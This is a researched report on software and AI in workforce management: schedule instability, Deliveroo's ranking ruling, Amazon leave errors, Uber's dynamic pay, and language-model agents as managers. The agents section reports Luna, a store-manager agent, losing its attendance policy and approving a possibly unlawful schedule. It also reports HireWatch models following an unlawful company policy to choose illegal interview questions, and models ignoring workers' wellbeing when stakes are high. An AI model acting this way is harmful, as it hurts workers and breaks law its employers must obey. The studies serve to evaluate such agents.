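Hourly workers can also lose pay after the week begins. If rain keeps customers away, a manager can send them home without pay for the hours cut, whereas the employer would still have to pay salaried staff. A researcher interviewed in Spotlight on Poverty's *Shift Scheduling Laws Can Boost Worker Well Being* describes this as employers shifting payroll risk onto individual workers.

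Farkas (2025), in *The Economic Incidence of Schedule Unpredictability in Hourly Work*, measured that risk with records from Homebase, which sells scheduling and payroll software to small businesses. The records cover nearly a million employees of American retail, food and drink businesses, and include both the hours on the schedule a day before each shift and the hours the employee worked.

In a typical week, workers' scheduled and actual hours differed by more than an hour. The lowest-paid workers tended to work less than scheduled, while the highest-paid tended to work more. Farkas used the weather, which employers can't control, to test whether slow business was a cause. The gap grew by 4% to 35% on rainy days and by 1% to 15% on unusually hot or cold days. It also grew by about 45 minutes a week after large increases in state minimum wages, so some workers got higher hourly pay but less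 predictable hours. Managers may well have made many of these changes by hand, so the study is better evidence about last-minute scheduling than about automation.

Last-minute scheduling is common. The Shift Project, run by researchers at Harvard and the University of California, Berkeley, surveys American workers in retail, food service, logistics and hospitality. *How Well is Fair Workweek Working?* (Schneider and Harknett, 2026) gives its figures for 2023 to 2025. Some 59% of workers regularly got their schedule less than two weeks ahead, 63% reported a change to the timing of a shift and 15% reported a cancelled shift. In the past month, about a quarter had worked an on-call shift, which requires workers to stay free without knowing whether there will be any work.

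A Shift Project newsletter (2025) summarises research linking short notice of schedules with workers' sense that supervisors treat them unfairly and without respect. This is a correlation, and a bad supervisor may well both give short notice and treat workers poorly.

### What happened when Gap steadied its schedules

Retailers generally assume that customer demand makes unstable schedules unavoidable. The clothing chain Gap let Williams and colleagues test this in 28 stores around San Francisco and Chicago between November 2015 and August 2016. Gap had just told all its American stores to publish schedules two weeks ahead and to stop using on-call shifts. Both groups in the experiment made these changes, so it tested the effect of further steps.

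The researchers randomly assigned 25 of the stores to treatment or control and kept three pilot stores in the treatment group, for a total of 19 treatment stores and nine control stores. Managers in the treatment stores agreed to make shift times and each person's working days more regular. They offered a core group of part-timers a "soft guarantee" of at least 20 hours a week. Staff could also swap shifts through an app. Gap paid for extra staff hours at 13 of the stores. Its software kept producing schedules as before, and the managers often overrode them.

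Schedules became only slightly steadier under the new practices, with 41% of shifts changing after publication, compared with 46% in other weeks. The 77 people in the core group went from an average of 21 hours a week to 26. The average part-timer gained no hours, and in the second quarter of 2016 staff in the treatment stores worked about 90 minutes a week less than those in the control stores. About half of the part-timers in both groups said they wanted more work.

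Gap did rather better. The 2018 report put the increase in median sales at 7%. The journal version, *Doing Well by Doing Good* (Kesavan, Lambert and colleagues, 2022), gives a 3.3% increase in sales and a 1.8% fall in labour hours, which together raised productivity by 5.1%. The journal's figures are probably more reliable, because they compare the stores by assigned group, whether or not a manager carried out every measure. By those figures, part of the productivity gain came from paying for fewer hours. Because the stores adopted several measures at once, nobody can tell which one raised sales.

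The experiment provides better evidence about why hours were unstable. Changes in customer numbers explained only 30% of the variation in weekly payroll hours, so software that predicted customer numbers perfectly could still leave workers with unstable hours. Store managers blamed headquarters for much of the rest, because it changed deliveries and promotions at short notice and sent senior executives on visits. One manager used 70 hours of staff time to prepare for a visit that never took place.

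A forecast can also carry an old mistake forward. If a store has too few staff and loses sales as a result, those low sales go into next year's forecast, and the software allots too few hours again.

Ten American jurisdictions now have laws that require notice of schedules, usually two weeks, and extra pay for late changes. Schneider and Harknett reviewed nine quantitative studies of these laws. The largest, from 2026, combined the effects of five laws and found that the share of workers with at least two weeks' notice rose by 13 percentage points. Changes to shift times became less common, but there was no significant effect on cancelled shifts. Most of the studies found no overall loss of hours or jobs, although one found a 9-point increase in part-time work and another found a 12% drop in hiring at three large employers in Philadelphia. (Schneider, Harknett or both worked on three of the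 nine studies, so the review is not a fully independent check.)

Employers increasingly rely on scheduling software to comply with these laws. According to the Shift Project, interviews with the people involved show that the legal rules are hard to translate into code.

### A ranking that ignored the reason for an absence

Deliveroo's food couriers in Italy chose their own shifts, but a ranking determined when they could choose. Three trade unions challenged the ranking system before a labour court in Bologna. The court's order of 31 December 2020 explains how the system worked (Tribunale di Bologna, 2021).

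Every Monday the app opened the following week's calendar in three stages. The 15% of couriers with the best statistics could book from 11:00, the next 25% from 15:00 and everyone else from 17:00. By 17:00 the first two groups had taken most of the good slots. Antonio Prisco, a courier who testified for the unions, had been in all three groups. He said he could book up to 40 hours in the first, 13 to 17 in the second and one or two in the third.

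A courier's statistics depended on reliability and on availability at busy times, which were 20:00 to 22:00 on Fridays, Saturdays and Sundays. Reliability fell when a courier booked a session but did not log in from inside the delivery zone within 15 minutes of its start. Cancelling less than 24 hours ahead could also lower the statistics. Prisco said that late cancellations had cut his reliability from 86% to 81% and moved him from the second group to the third. By his estimates, a five-point drop meant he lost at least 11 hours of work a week.

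Couriers lost the same standing in the ranking whether they skipped a session for a trivial reason or because they were on strike, ill or looking after a sick child. Zompì held that this was indirect discrimination, in which a rule that looks neutral puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. The ruling mainly concerns strikers, but she applied the same reasoning to illness, disability and the care of children.

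Deliveroo argued that booking was optional because couriers could also log in without one if a zone had room. It added that a courier on strike could log in and refuse every order. Zompì replied that bookings could fill most of the available sessions, and that having to travel to the delivery zone is incompatible with a strike.

Deliveroo's own witness said that the company did consider the reason for an absence in two situations, when an accident kept a courier from working consecutive shifts and when the site crashed. A program could then simulate attendance so that the courier kept the earlier statistics. Zompì concluded that Deliveroo could correct the ranking and had deliberately chosen not to for strikes or illness.

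The court awarded the unions €50,000 and ordered Deliveroo to publish the decision. Deliveroo had already dropped the ranking on 2 November 2020. According to Wray, in *Italian Union Hails Court Victory over ‘Discriminatory’ Deliveroo Algorithm*, the company pointed out that the system was no longer in use and said it would consider an appeal. (The title of IREL's *Italy, Order of the Court of Bologna* (2020) attributes the discrimination to Frank, another Deliveroo algorithm. Deliveroo told the court that Frank assigned orders and had nothing to do with bookings.)

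### Approved leave that looked like absence

Deliveroo chose not to consider the reasons for most absences. Amazon's leave system held the reasons, but they did not always reach the programs that acted on absences.

A worker's job and pay during leave depend on several records matching. The leave record holds the approved dates, the attendance record lists the shifts the worker was due to work, and the payroll record shows how much to pay for the time away. If the approval doesn't reach the attendance record, every missed shift looks like an unexcused absence, and enough of those can lead to dismissal. If it doesn't reach payroll correctly, the worker is underpaid.

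Jodi Kantor, Karen Weise and Grace Ashford of The New York Times reported in *Inside Amazon's Worst Human Resources Problem* (2021) that Amazon ran its leave system on a patchwork of programs that often did not exchange data. Current and former human resources staff told the newspaper that attendance software had marked people on leave as no-shows, and that some of those people had lost their jobs.

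Tara Jones, an Amazon warehouse worker in Oklahoma with a newborn baby, noticed that $90 was missing from a payment of $540. She reported it, but the error kept happening, and she eventually emailed Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder. Her email led to an internal investigation, which found that for at least a year and a half Amazon had been underpaying workers on leave. The problem might have affected as many as 179 other warehouses. Amazon said it was still identifying and repaying people when her case was reported.

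The evidence for the underpayments is strong because it includes Amazon's own confidential findings. The evidence for the wrongful dismissals depends more on what staff remembered, and the number of those dismissals is unknown. In both cases, a program treated missing information as a fact about the worker, much as happened when Ibrahim Diallo lost his contract over a missing renewal. A human resources officer who looked only at the attendance record would have seen a run of unexplained absences and might have approved the dismissal in good faith.

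### Pay set one worker at a time

Most employers set pay by a rule that workers can know in advance, such as an hourly rate or a fixed commission. Software lets employers calculate a separate amount for each worker and each job. The legal scholar Veena Dubal calls one form of this "algorithmic wage discrimination" in *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023).

The term is based on price discrimination, in which a seller charges different customers different prices for the same thing. In Dubal's account, a company uses detailed data on workers' behaviour, along with location, supply and demand, to pay different hourly amounts for broadly similar work. She objects to both the inequality and the uncertainty. The formula is hidden and keeps changing, so workers cannot predict what they will earn for an hour's work, which Dubal likens to gambling. She wants the law to ban the practice.

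One reply to Dubal is that pay has always varied. Salespeople earn commission, waiters earn tips, and higher pay at busy times can draw drivers to where passengers need them. But a salesperson on a 5% commission can check the calculation. Dubal's objection is most serious if a company also uses what it knows about a person to find the least they will accept. Outsiders can't easily establish whether any company does this.

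Uber's British drivers provide some of the best evidence on what happens when a company abandons a fixed pay formula. Uber used to set fares by time and distance and keep a fixed share of each fare, at first 20% and later 25%. In February 2023 it began introducing dynamic pricing, under which the passenger's fare and the driver's pay vary independently from trip to trip. Drivers can no longer see what the passenger paid, and Uber bars them from asking.

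For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), Binns, Stein and colleagues obtained Uber drivers' records through data protection law, which entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. With Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, they pooled the records of 258 drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips from 2016 to 2024. Uber's files had no trip number to connect fares with payments, so the researchers matched them by time.

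How much pay fell depends on which time counts as work. Uber counts the drive to the passenger and the trip itself. An employment tribunal also counted the time when a driver is logged in and available, and the UK Supreme Court upheld that view in 2021. The figures below compare the year before dynamic pricing with the year after. They are adjusted for inflation but do not subtract costs such as fuel.

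| Definition of working time | Hourly pay before | Hourly pay after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |
| The tribunal's | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |

Most of the gap between the two changes comes from the time drivers spend waiting for jobs, which Uber does not pay for. In most months since 2023, drivers have spent more time waiting than carrying passengers. Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour and 21 earned more.

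Before the study appeared, an Uber spokesman responded to press reports that the company sometimes took as much as 47% of a fare. He said this was not the case when averaged over a week and that Uber's share had been stable for many years. Binns and colleagues partly confirm this. They found that the mean share stayed at 25%, but the median rose to 29% and Uber tended to take a larger share of expensive trips.

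An average of percentages can hide this. If Uber kept 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, its average share would be 25%, but it would have kept £17 of the £50, or 34%. In the study, the amount Uber kept per hour of driving after paying the driver rose 38%, from £8.47 to £11.70. The earlier figure covers January 2020 to February 2022, which includes the pandemic, because Uber's files lacked usable fares for the following year.

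The researchers also tested whether past trips could predict pay. Models trained on trips from 2022 failed completely on trips from 2023, but models trained on 2023 did well on 2024. That suggests the pattern of pay changed sharply, and that drivers could then gradually learn the new one. This is the weakest of the results, though, because the scores vary a lot and a model trained on trips from 2017 predicted 2023 fairly well.

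The study cannot separate the effect of dynamic pricing from that of other changes at the time, such as an influx of new drivers. Its 258 volunteers may also have had more trouble with Uber than most of the company's roughly 100,000 British drivers. The study also does not prove that Uber sets pay by what it knows about each driver. Pay varied by trip, and Uber's chief executive told investors in 2024 that the company was working on targeting trips to drivers according to their preferences and behaviour. But drivers who earned more also tended to accept more of the trips they were offered, which might explain part of the difference in earnings.

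Evidence from 2026 suggests that opaque pay is a problem well beyond Britain. The gig workers and other people Kumar and Narayanan interviewed in India said platforms changed rates without agreement and imposed penalties that could wipe out a week's income. Some penalties were for delays the workers could not control, such as those caused by traffic. These accounts come from a small group and do not show how often this happens. Deductions can also be automatic, as they were for the Ola drivers who went to court in Amsterdam.

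### A year of small cuts

In this invented example, a shop worker has five five-hour shifts a week, 50 weeks a year, at $16 an hour, so she expects to earn $20,000 a year. Scheduling software ends two of her shifts half an hour early each week because the shop is quiet. Timekeeping software rounds six minutes off every shift. A lower performance score reduces her hourly rate by 40 cents.

| Automatic change | Weekly loss | Loss over 50 weeks |
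|---|---|---|
| Two early finishes | $16.00 | $800 |
| Rounding on five shifts | $8.00 | $400 |
| 40 cents less for each of the remaining 23.5 hours | $9.40 | $470 |
| **Total** | **$33.40** | **$1,670** |

She loses a little over 8% of her annual pay, which is more than four weeks' wages. If the shop had dismissed her and she had found an identical job four weeks later, she would have lost less, $1,600.

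She would have noticed the dismissal, but a loss of $33 a week is much harder to notice when hours vary anyway. In the Gap stores, the standard deviation of a worker's weekly hours averaged 71% of their mean. For someone who averages 25 hours, that is about 18 hours, so a cut of an hour and a half is easy to miss. Tara Jones had an advantage because she knew roughly what her leave payment should have been.

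A worker who does notice these changes may find no single decision to challenge. The early finishes came from a forecast, the rounding from a setting and the lower rate from a score, and different people may be responsible for each. Each change also has a plausible explanation. The shop was quiet on Tuesday, so a manager who reviews only that early finish will probably find nothing wrong.

The small sums involved also discourage complaints. An early finish costs her $8, less than she earns in the hour it might take to dispute it. The same changes add up for the employer, since 500 workers in her position would lose a total of $835,000 a year. AI agents could make such changes even easier. Workday's agent can already edit time entries for ten workers at a manager's request, and Luna, the agent in charge of the San Francisco shop, handled shifts and leave.

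Even the methods for calculating compensation tend to be designed for dismissals. Washington's formula for lost wages, for example, starts from what a driver earned before deactivation. A driver whose pay has fallen by 8% over a year has no deactivation date to use, and the lower earnings gradually become the baseline.

Pooling records makes small losses easier to see. It took 258 sets of records to show that Uber kept a larger share of expensive fares across the whole group of drivers, which no single driver could have discovered. Similarly, the Bologna unions sued over the rule itself, with no individual courier as claimant, so they did not have to prove how many hours any one person had lost.

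## How do language-model agents behave as managers?

The fullest record of a language-model agent making decisions about staff comes from Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by the agent Luna. The OECD's summary of the dismissal there left unclear whether a person reviewed it. Other accounts show that people started the process and took part at almost every stage. Two experiments from 2026 cover far more models, but they use much simpler tasks, and one is about hiring.

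### What Luna controlled

Andon Labs, a start-up that tests how well AI agents run real businesses, opened the shop in April 2026. It signed a three-year lease, gave Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna chose the stock, set prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. It runs the shop through security cameras, email, a phone line and the company card. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, lists staff schedules among the decisions Luna mostly makes without human input. An agent's description of its own independence is weak evidence, but the press accounts also describe Luna scheduling staff and answering their requests.

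Andon Labs was the workers' legal employer. Fortune (2026) reports that the workers had guaranteed pay and full legal protections, and that the lab promised in its launch post that nobody's livelihood would depend on an AI's judgement alone, "for now". In the same post, which Blooloop quotes at more length, the lab predicts that people will eventually be unable to stay in the loop and that such guarantees will become "intractable". The protections were part of the experiment, so an ordinary employer using a similar agent might not offer them.

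Sources disagree about which model Luna ran on. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) names Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, as does TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarised an article in The Decoder. The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6. The OECD's April entry, *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), mentions models from both Anthropic and Google. The most likely explanation is that Andon Labs changed models at some point after the opening. There is better support for Opus 4.8 as the model in use at the time of the dismissal, but this is a guess. If it is right, one model may have overlooked much of the lateness and another may have recommended the dismissal.

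### Seventeen late arrivals in 23 shifts

Luna wrote an employee handbook six days before it hired the worker, according to TechFeed. Under the handbook, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would bring a formal written warning, and repeated lateness after that could lead to dismissal.

Luna then lost track of the handbook, which Andon Labs says "disappeared" from the agent's memory. A language model works only from the text it is given at each step, so an agent that runs for months has to store notes and retrieve them when they matter. According to TechFeed, the lab's more general explanation is that current agents follow direct instructions well but are poor at retaining knowledge over long periods and at acting without a prompt.

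The worker came late to 17 of 23 shifts. On one of those shifts, the worker was alone and opened the shop 68 minutes late. Luna formally recorded six of the late arrivals and let the other 11 pass. The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* reports that Luna would answer news of a late arrival with "no worries".

Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, describes other problems. When the worker asked to buy snacks with the company card, Luna agreed and then withdrew its permission, but the worker bought them anyway. Another time, the worker said they were going to the store, and Luna ordered them to stop because nobody else was there to watch the shop.

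Eventually the lab's staff asked Luna to do "a deep memory search" for its guidelines and then to consider whether the worker was the right fit. Luna found the rule but did not recommend dismissal at first. TechFeed describes its first proposal as a verbal caution, while Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* and Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* describe it as a formal warning.

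A researcher then pointed out that there had already been several formal discussions, including written warnings. Luna reviewed the whole history and recommended dismissal, citing the lateness, the breach of spending rules, the ignored instructions and general unreliability. It also offered the alternative of a final written warning with a two-week improvement plan.

People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried out the dismissal. Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026) reports that Luna had advised dismissing the worker through a conversation, so a person had to do it. The lab announced the dismissal in a blog post on 14 August 2026, but the press reports do not give the date it took place.

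The accounts conflict on how much warning the worker had. Ynetnews and The Next Web describe months of escalating warnings and extra training. But in an earlier post, summarised by TechFeed, Andon Labs counted 27 unexcused late arrivals without a single warning. That post covered both Luna and Mona, the agent that runs the lab's café in Stockholm. Perhaps the warnings came after the period it covered. Warnings matter because a worker who has heard "no worries" many times could reasonably conclude that being late was acceptable.

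Of the four degrees of automation, this case fits software that recommends. The lab's staff asked whether the worker was the right fit, corrected Luna when it proposed something milder, and then approved the result. The Next Web reports that Lukas Petersson, one of the lab's founders, said the lab would have intervened over an illegal or unethical decision and did not think this was one. He may well be right on the facts, but the staff's review could not be much of a check on Luna, because the same people had supplied the prompt and the missing evidence.

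### Replaying the decision

Andon Labs ran the same scenario three times on each of seven models. TechFeed reports that four models recommended dismissal in all three runs and that GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, never did. TechFeed gives no separate results for the other two. If both gave mixed answers, between 14 and 16 of the 21 runs ended in a recommendation to dismiss.

According to The Star, the lab concluded that the most advanced models would have made the same decision as Luna and that weaker ones were more hesitant. After someone on X predicted that GPT-4o, a much older OpenAI model, would not fire the worker, the lab tested it too, and it chose dismissal in 20% of runs. That figure requires at least five runs, so the lab must have tested GPT-4o more often than the others. GPT-4o had a reputation for agreeing too readily with its users, and TechFeed notes that the result fits this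 but does not prove a connection.

Three runs per model is very few. A model that recommends dismissal 60% of the time would recommend it in all three runs about one time in five, and a model that recommends it 40% of the time would have the same chance of never recommending it. GPT-5.6 Terra also doesn't fit the trend, because it is far newer than GPT-4o but seems no more likely to recommend dismissal.

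The replays also start late in the sequence of events. Luna had not noticed the worker's 17 late arrivals on its own, and before it made its recommendation, people had told it to find the handbook and consider the worker's future. If the replays kept those prompts, they measured what a model recommends when someone asks it about dismissal, but not whether it would notice the lateness unprompted.

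### Time off, rotas and a replacement

Luna and Mona approved all 26 leave requests, according to TechFeed. The Hustle reports that Luna granted days off even when this forced the shop to close, and that it once offered to lend an employee money. Approving every request is pleasant for staff, but it means the agents were not really weighing them. Workers who depend on a colleague being there, or on the shop earning enough to stay open, have some reason to want a manager who sometimes refuses leave.

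Luna was lenient with workers but did not protect them from overwork. It approved a schedule of seven days in a row, which may have breached California's labour law because the state can require extra pay for such a week. Andon Labs, as the employer, would have been responsible for any breach. Luna could approve both this schedule and every day off a worker asked for, probably because it was agreeing to whatever was proposed.

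Luna also had simpler failures. The day after the shop opened, it lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in. Moneywise reports that it once scheduled a technician and a member of the lab's staff for early on a Sunday, when the staff member was not due to work. In June, two doctors tried to buy something while Luna was offline, and the employee on duty could not take their money because nobody had authorised it.

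Luna may also have paid women less than men. SFist reported this in an April headline, which Barmann's article links to. Luna had hired only about three people, too few to tell which of many possible explanations would account for a difference in pay. An employer with 3,000 staff could test for such a pattern, and would probably need to.

One of the remaining employees told Pirate Wires that the job was the easiest he had ever had, and called Luna "a damn near non-entity". The dismissal had not unsettled him, because he had found his former colleague unreliable. He was more worried that the shop was not making money. According to The Hustle, the shop had lost $62,000 after four months, though rent would account for about $30,000 of that.

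Luna was more lenient still when it looked for a replacement. This is evidence about hiring, but it comes from the same agent and shows how it used what it had learned from the dismissal. Barmann reports that the candidate it favoured was possibly underqualified and had missed the first interview. TechFeed gives the results of the replays:

| Stage of the replay | Result in 21 runs |
|---|---|
| First look at the application | All 21 recommended hiring |
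| After a reminder of the dismissed worker's conduct | 18 wanted to check references first |
| After a paid trial shift, with no referee reached | 17 recommended hiring again |

The models treated the candidate's frequent job changes as a sign of broad experience. A reminder changed most of their recommendations, but the change did not last once references proved hard to get. In the real case, Andon Labs required at least one reference. Nobody could get one, so the candidate did not get the job.

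### When the employer's policy is unlawful

Luna failed to apply a lawful rule because the rule was no longer in view. *HireWatch* (Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt, 2026) tested nearly the opposite situation, in which a visible company policy pushes models to break the law. The experiment covers job interviews, and there seems to be no comparable study of decisions about existing staff.

American law restricts what employers may ask applicants about matters such as disability, pregnancy, religion and family. The researchers built a bank of 200 interview questions, 50 unlawful and 150 lawful, and nine American lawyers checked the labels. Each model received a job description and had to choose 25 questions. The measure is the share of its choices that are unlawful:

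illegal selection rate = unlawful questions chosen ÷ all questions chosen

A model that picks two unlawful questions out of 25 scores 8%. Picking at random would average 25%, so a score above that means the model favoured unlawful questions.

The study covered 18 models from seven companies. In the three mildest conditions, the models saw the job title alone, the title and a list of duties, or the title, the duties and a working condition such as long hours of standing. No model scored above 6.6% in any of these. The other four conditions each added a memo, and the rates rose significantly in all four. The researchers then repeated the test with a detailed instruction that named the relevant laws.

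| Memo | What it tells the model | Median fall in the rate with the legal instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring manager | Look into the candidate's home life and health | 1.2 percentage points |
| Senior operations | The guidelines are known, but assess the whole person | 0.4 points |
| Company policy | An internal standard requires questions on certain areas | 10.6 points |
| Insurer | The insurance carrier rules out pre-existing conditions | 7.5 points |

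The policy and insurance memos worsened decisions the most, so the legal instruction had the most room to improve them in those cases. A personal request from a senior manager had the least effect. This suggests that a model is more likely to go along with an unlawful demand when it looks like an established rule than when a senior manager personally asks for it. This is worrying for personnel work, where so many instructions come as policy.

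Human resources professionals did the same task under two of the conditions. With only the job duties to go on, 1.2% of their choices were unlawful. With the policy memo, the figure rose to 11.6%, or about three questions in 25. Nine of the 18 models did worse than that under the same memo, and six exceeded 20%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro went from zero to 63.4%, about 16 questions in 25. So people give way to such a memo too, and the weaker half of the models give way further. (The human groups were small, with 36 to 41 people in the comparison.)

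The legal instruction brought the professionals back down to 1.9%. It also worked well on many models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, fell from 36.9% to 1.2%, averaged over the four memos. Adding the full text of the laws made very little further difference, which Nghiem and colleagues take as a sign that the models already contained the legal knowledge and needed only an instruction to follow the law. But an employer who has written an unlawful policy may not think to add that instruction.

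Newer models generally did better. Under the insurance memo, the rate for OpenAI's models fell from 41.7% for GPT-4o-mini to 28.6% for GPT-4.1-mini, 2.9% for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.6% for GPT-5.4. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 stayed near zero throughout. Both of the best performers are already behind the current models, so the high rates are more representative of older and cheaper models than of the strongest ones now on sale. But employers do not always buy the strongest model, and they sometimes keep an old one for years.

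A few features of the test affect how reliable its scores are. The researchers switched off extended reasoning in three models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, so its score of 63.4% may be higher than it would be in normal use. They also counted a refusal to answer as zero, which makes any model that refused look better. The lawyers agreed with only 86.7% of the unlawful labels. They disagreed mostly because some thought a question could be evidence of discrimination without being a violation in itself. A practical-looking question about childcare arrangements was among the unlawful questions that models chose most often.

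### How much a worker's enjoyment counts

Assigning work is a more ordinary part of managing than dismissing people, and it affects everyone on a team. In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026) asked 800 people and 21 language models to play a manager assigning each of a series of projects to either a human worker or an AI system.

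For each project, the manager saw two numbers. One was the difference in expected accuracy between the worker and the AI. The other, on a scale from −100 to 100, was how much more or less the worker would enjoy the project than their usual task. The researchers fitted a statistical model to the choices and calculated an exchange rate:

exchange rate = weight on accuracy ÷ weight on enjoyment

The first 200 people needed about 3.5 points of worker enjoyment to make up for each point by which the AI was more accurate. They gave more weight to sparing someone an unpleasant project than to offering a pleasant one.

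Most models also gave some weight to enjoyment, but 13 of the 21 traded it off at rates significantly different from people's, and eight of those 13 gave it less weight than people did. Six models weighed pleasure more heavily than displeasure, while people did the opposite.

The gap grew when the researchers labelled the projects as low, medium or high stakes. The other 600 people's exchange rate rose from 3.0 at low stakes to 6.1 at high stakes, so a worker's enjoyment could still change the decision on high-stakes projects. The models' rates changed much more. Of the 21 models, 17 gave enjoyment more weight than people did at low stakes, but 19 gave it less at high stakes. Eleven had high-stakes exchange rates above 20, which in this experiment means that enjoyment could never outweigh a difference in accuracy. Five models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, chose the more accurate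 worker every time accuracy and enjoyment conflicted.

Whether these models considered the worker at all could depend on whether the project was labelled high stakes. An average across all projects would hide this and make the models look fairly considerate. In a real company, the employer would write the label. Firms tend to mark every project as high stakes, and a firm that did so would get an AI manager that ignores what its staff like or dislike.

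The study's conditions were very different from those of a real workplace. The participants were Americans recruited online, not practising managers, and each decision concerned a different imaginary worker who could not complain or resign. The models also received an exact figure for enjoyment, which no manager has. The experiment did not test dismissal, pay or leave, so it is weak evidence that a model which ignores enjoyment would also ignore hardship.

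### Too lenient or too harsh?

This evidence could be read as showing that agents are too lenient and forgetful to manage anyone. The leave approvals, the unpunished lateness and the lost rota support that reading, as does Petersson's view that a human manager would have dismissed the worker much sooner. Better memory might solve much of the problem, since Luna did apply its rule, with some pushing, after finding it.

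The other reading is that the leniency is a temporary weakness, and that more capable agents will enforce rules more harshly than people do. Petersson told Inc., in remarks carried by The Star, that developers increasingly train models to be more ruthless and to follow goals. The replays and the models that considered only accuracy when the stakes were high give this some support. But The Next Web reports that Petersson also said the experiment itself had not shown an AI being more ruthless than a human boss.

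The replays are weaker evidence for the second reading than they seem. Recommending dismissal for someone who was late to 17 of 23 shifts is not especially harsh, particularly after people had asked the question and mentioned earlier warnings. A useful test would apply the same attendance rule to a different worker, such as someone with exactly three late arrivals, all because of a sick child, or someone whose bus route had changed. Recommending dismissal in those cases would show a harshness that Luna's case cannot. HireWatch also complicates the second reading, because OpenAI's newer models were much better at resisting an unlawful policy. Greater capability might bring both stricter enforcement of lawful rules and more resistance to unlawful ones.

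The text these models were given seems to have affected their decisions more than any settled tendency to be kind or strict. Luna forgave lateness while the handbook was missing, and recommended dismissal after people showed it the handbook and the warnings. Many of the HireWatch models followed an unlawful policy until they were instructed to obey the law, and the models in the allocation study changed their priorities when a label changed. If that is right, the employer who writes the policies and prompts has a great deal of control over how harsh the agent is, and workers may find that a tolerant manager becomes strict overnight after an edit to that text.

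This one shop shows that an agent can lose its own attendance policy for months and can recommend a dismissal that the employer then carries out. It doesn't show how often either would happen elsewhere, and all 21 replays used the same worker's record. Andon Labs also chose what to publish, and the published case against the unnamed worker comes from the employer. Barmann regards the shop as mainly a marketing tool for the company. The other employee's remarks to Pirate Wires support the lab's account of unreliability, but as far as anyone has reported, he had not seen the logs.

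The agent's forgetfulness may not have helped the worker, either. The worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and at that rate the third late arrival would have come around the fourth or fifth shift. If the lateness was unexcused, an agent that remembered its own rule would have issued a formal warning then, and the worker would have had most of the remaining shifts to start arriving on time.

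## Does human approval make a difference?

Employers accused of letting software dismiss someone often reply that a person approved the decision. Amazon gave this answer about its Flex drivers, and Uber gave it about Pa Edrissa Manjang. At Andon Labs, people did approve Luna's recommendation, but they had also supplied the prompt and the missing evidence. Approval protects a worker only if the approver could have found a mistake and would have acted on it. Outsiders rarely get to check this, but they did in Amsterdam, where drivers took Uber and Ola, a rival ride-hailing company, to court, and Uber had to explain to judges what its reviewers did.

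### How Uber won in 2021

The drivers worked in Britain and Portugal, and presumably sued in Amsterdam because Uber has its European headquarters there. The App Drivers & Couriers Union supported them, as did Worker Info Exchange, the non-profit that helped Binns and colleagues pool Uber's pay records. Uber had deactivated four of the drivers for alleged fraud. Others wanted the data the companies held about them, partly to prove they were employees.

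The drivers relied on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Article 22 restricts decisions that seriously affect a person and are made by software alone, so the four deactivated drivers' case depended largely on whether Uber's staff had really taken part in deactivating them.

Uber told the Amsterdam District Court that its software only detected signs of possible fraud, which a specialised team then investigated. De Clercq, a Dutch law firm, reports that two members of the team had to agree before Uber deactivated an account. In March 2021 the court accepted that this was meaningful human intervention. Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) explain in *The Ola & Uber judgments* that it did so partly because the drivers had not contested Uber's description, and Dutch civil courts treat uncontested statements as proven. The drivers also lost their claim to an explanation of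 the software's logic, because that right applied only to fully automated decisions.

Ola did worse in its own case. When its system classed a ride as invalid, it deducted a penalty from the driver's pay with no person involved. The court ordered Ola to tell drivers the main criteria and how those criteria figured in the decision, so that drivers could check whether a deduction was correct. Gellert and colleagues knew of no European court that had required such an explanation before.

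A month later the same court annulled another set of Uber deactivations and ordered the company to restore the accounts within a week, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). The ruling is weak evidence about Uber's reviewers. UNLEASH (2021) reports that the order covered six drivers and that Uber said it had not known about the case until that week. Brave New Europe's *The legal battle for Uber drivers' data rights* says, in its introduction to an interview with the drivers' lawyer, that the drivers won one of their four cases by default. It was probably this one, in which case the judges never heard Uber's side.

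### What persuaded the appeal court

The four deactivated drivers appealed, and this time they disputed Uber's description. *Uber judgment*, an analysis by the Serbian law firm BDK Advokati, gives the most detail. Uber's fraud software, ERAF, applied dozens of rules to drivers' data. Two employees from the operational risk team then made the final decision under internal protocols, which required them to look at facts beyond the software's output. As described, this was the same procedure that the lower court had accepted.

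On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that three of the four driver deactivations were nonetheless based solely on automated processing.

| | Drivers 1, 2 and 4 | Driver 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's message | Alleged fraud without specific details | Described the behaviour behind the decision |
| Contact before deactivation | No evidence of any | A personal interview |
| The court's finding | Solely automated | Real human intervention was plausible |

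For the first three, Uber could not show how its employees had influenced the outcome. The reviewers worked in Krakow, and the judges noted that Uber had not made clear their qualifications or knowledge, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*, which draws on the claimants' statement. Uber also gave no cases or figures showing that the team had ever spoken to a driver after a temporary block and only then decided whether to make it permanent, according to WageIndicator's summary of the judgment, *April 2023*. In wording quoted by Fountain Court Chambers, whose barrister Jacob Turner advised the drivers' lawyer, the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act".

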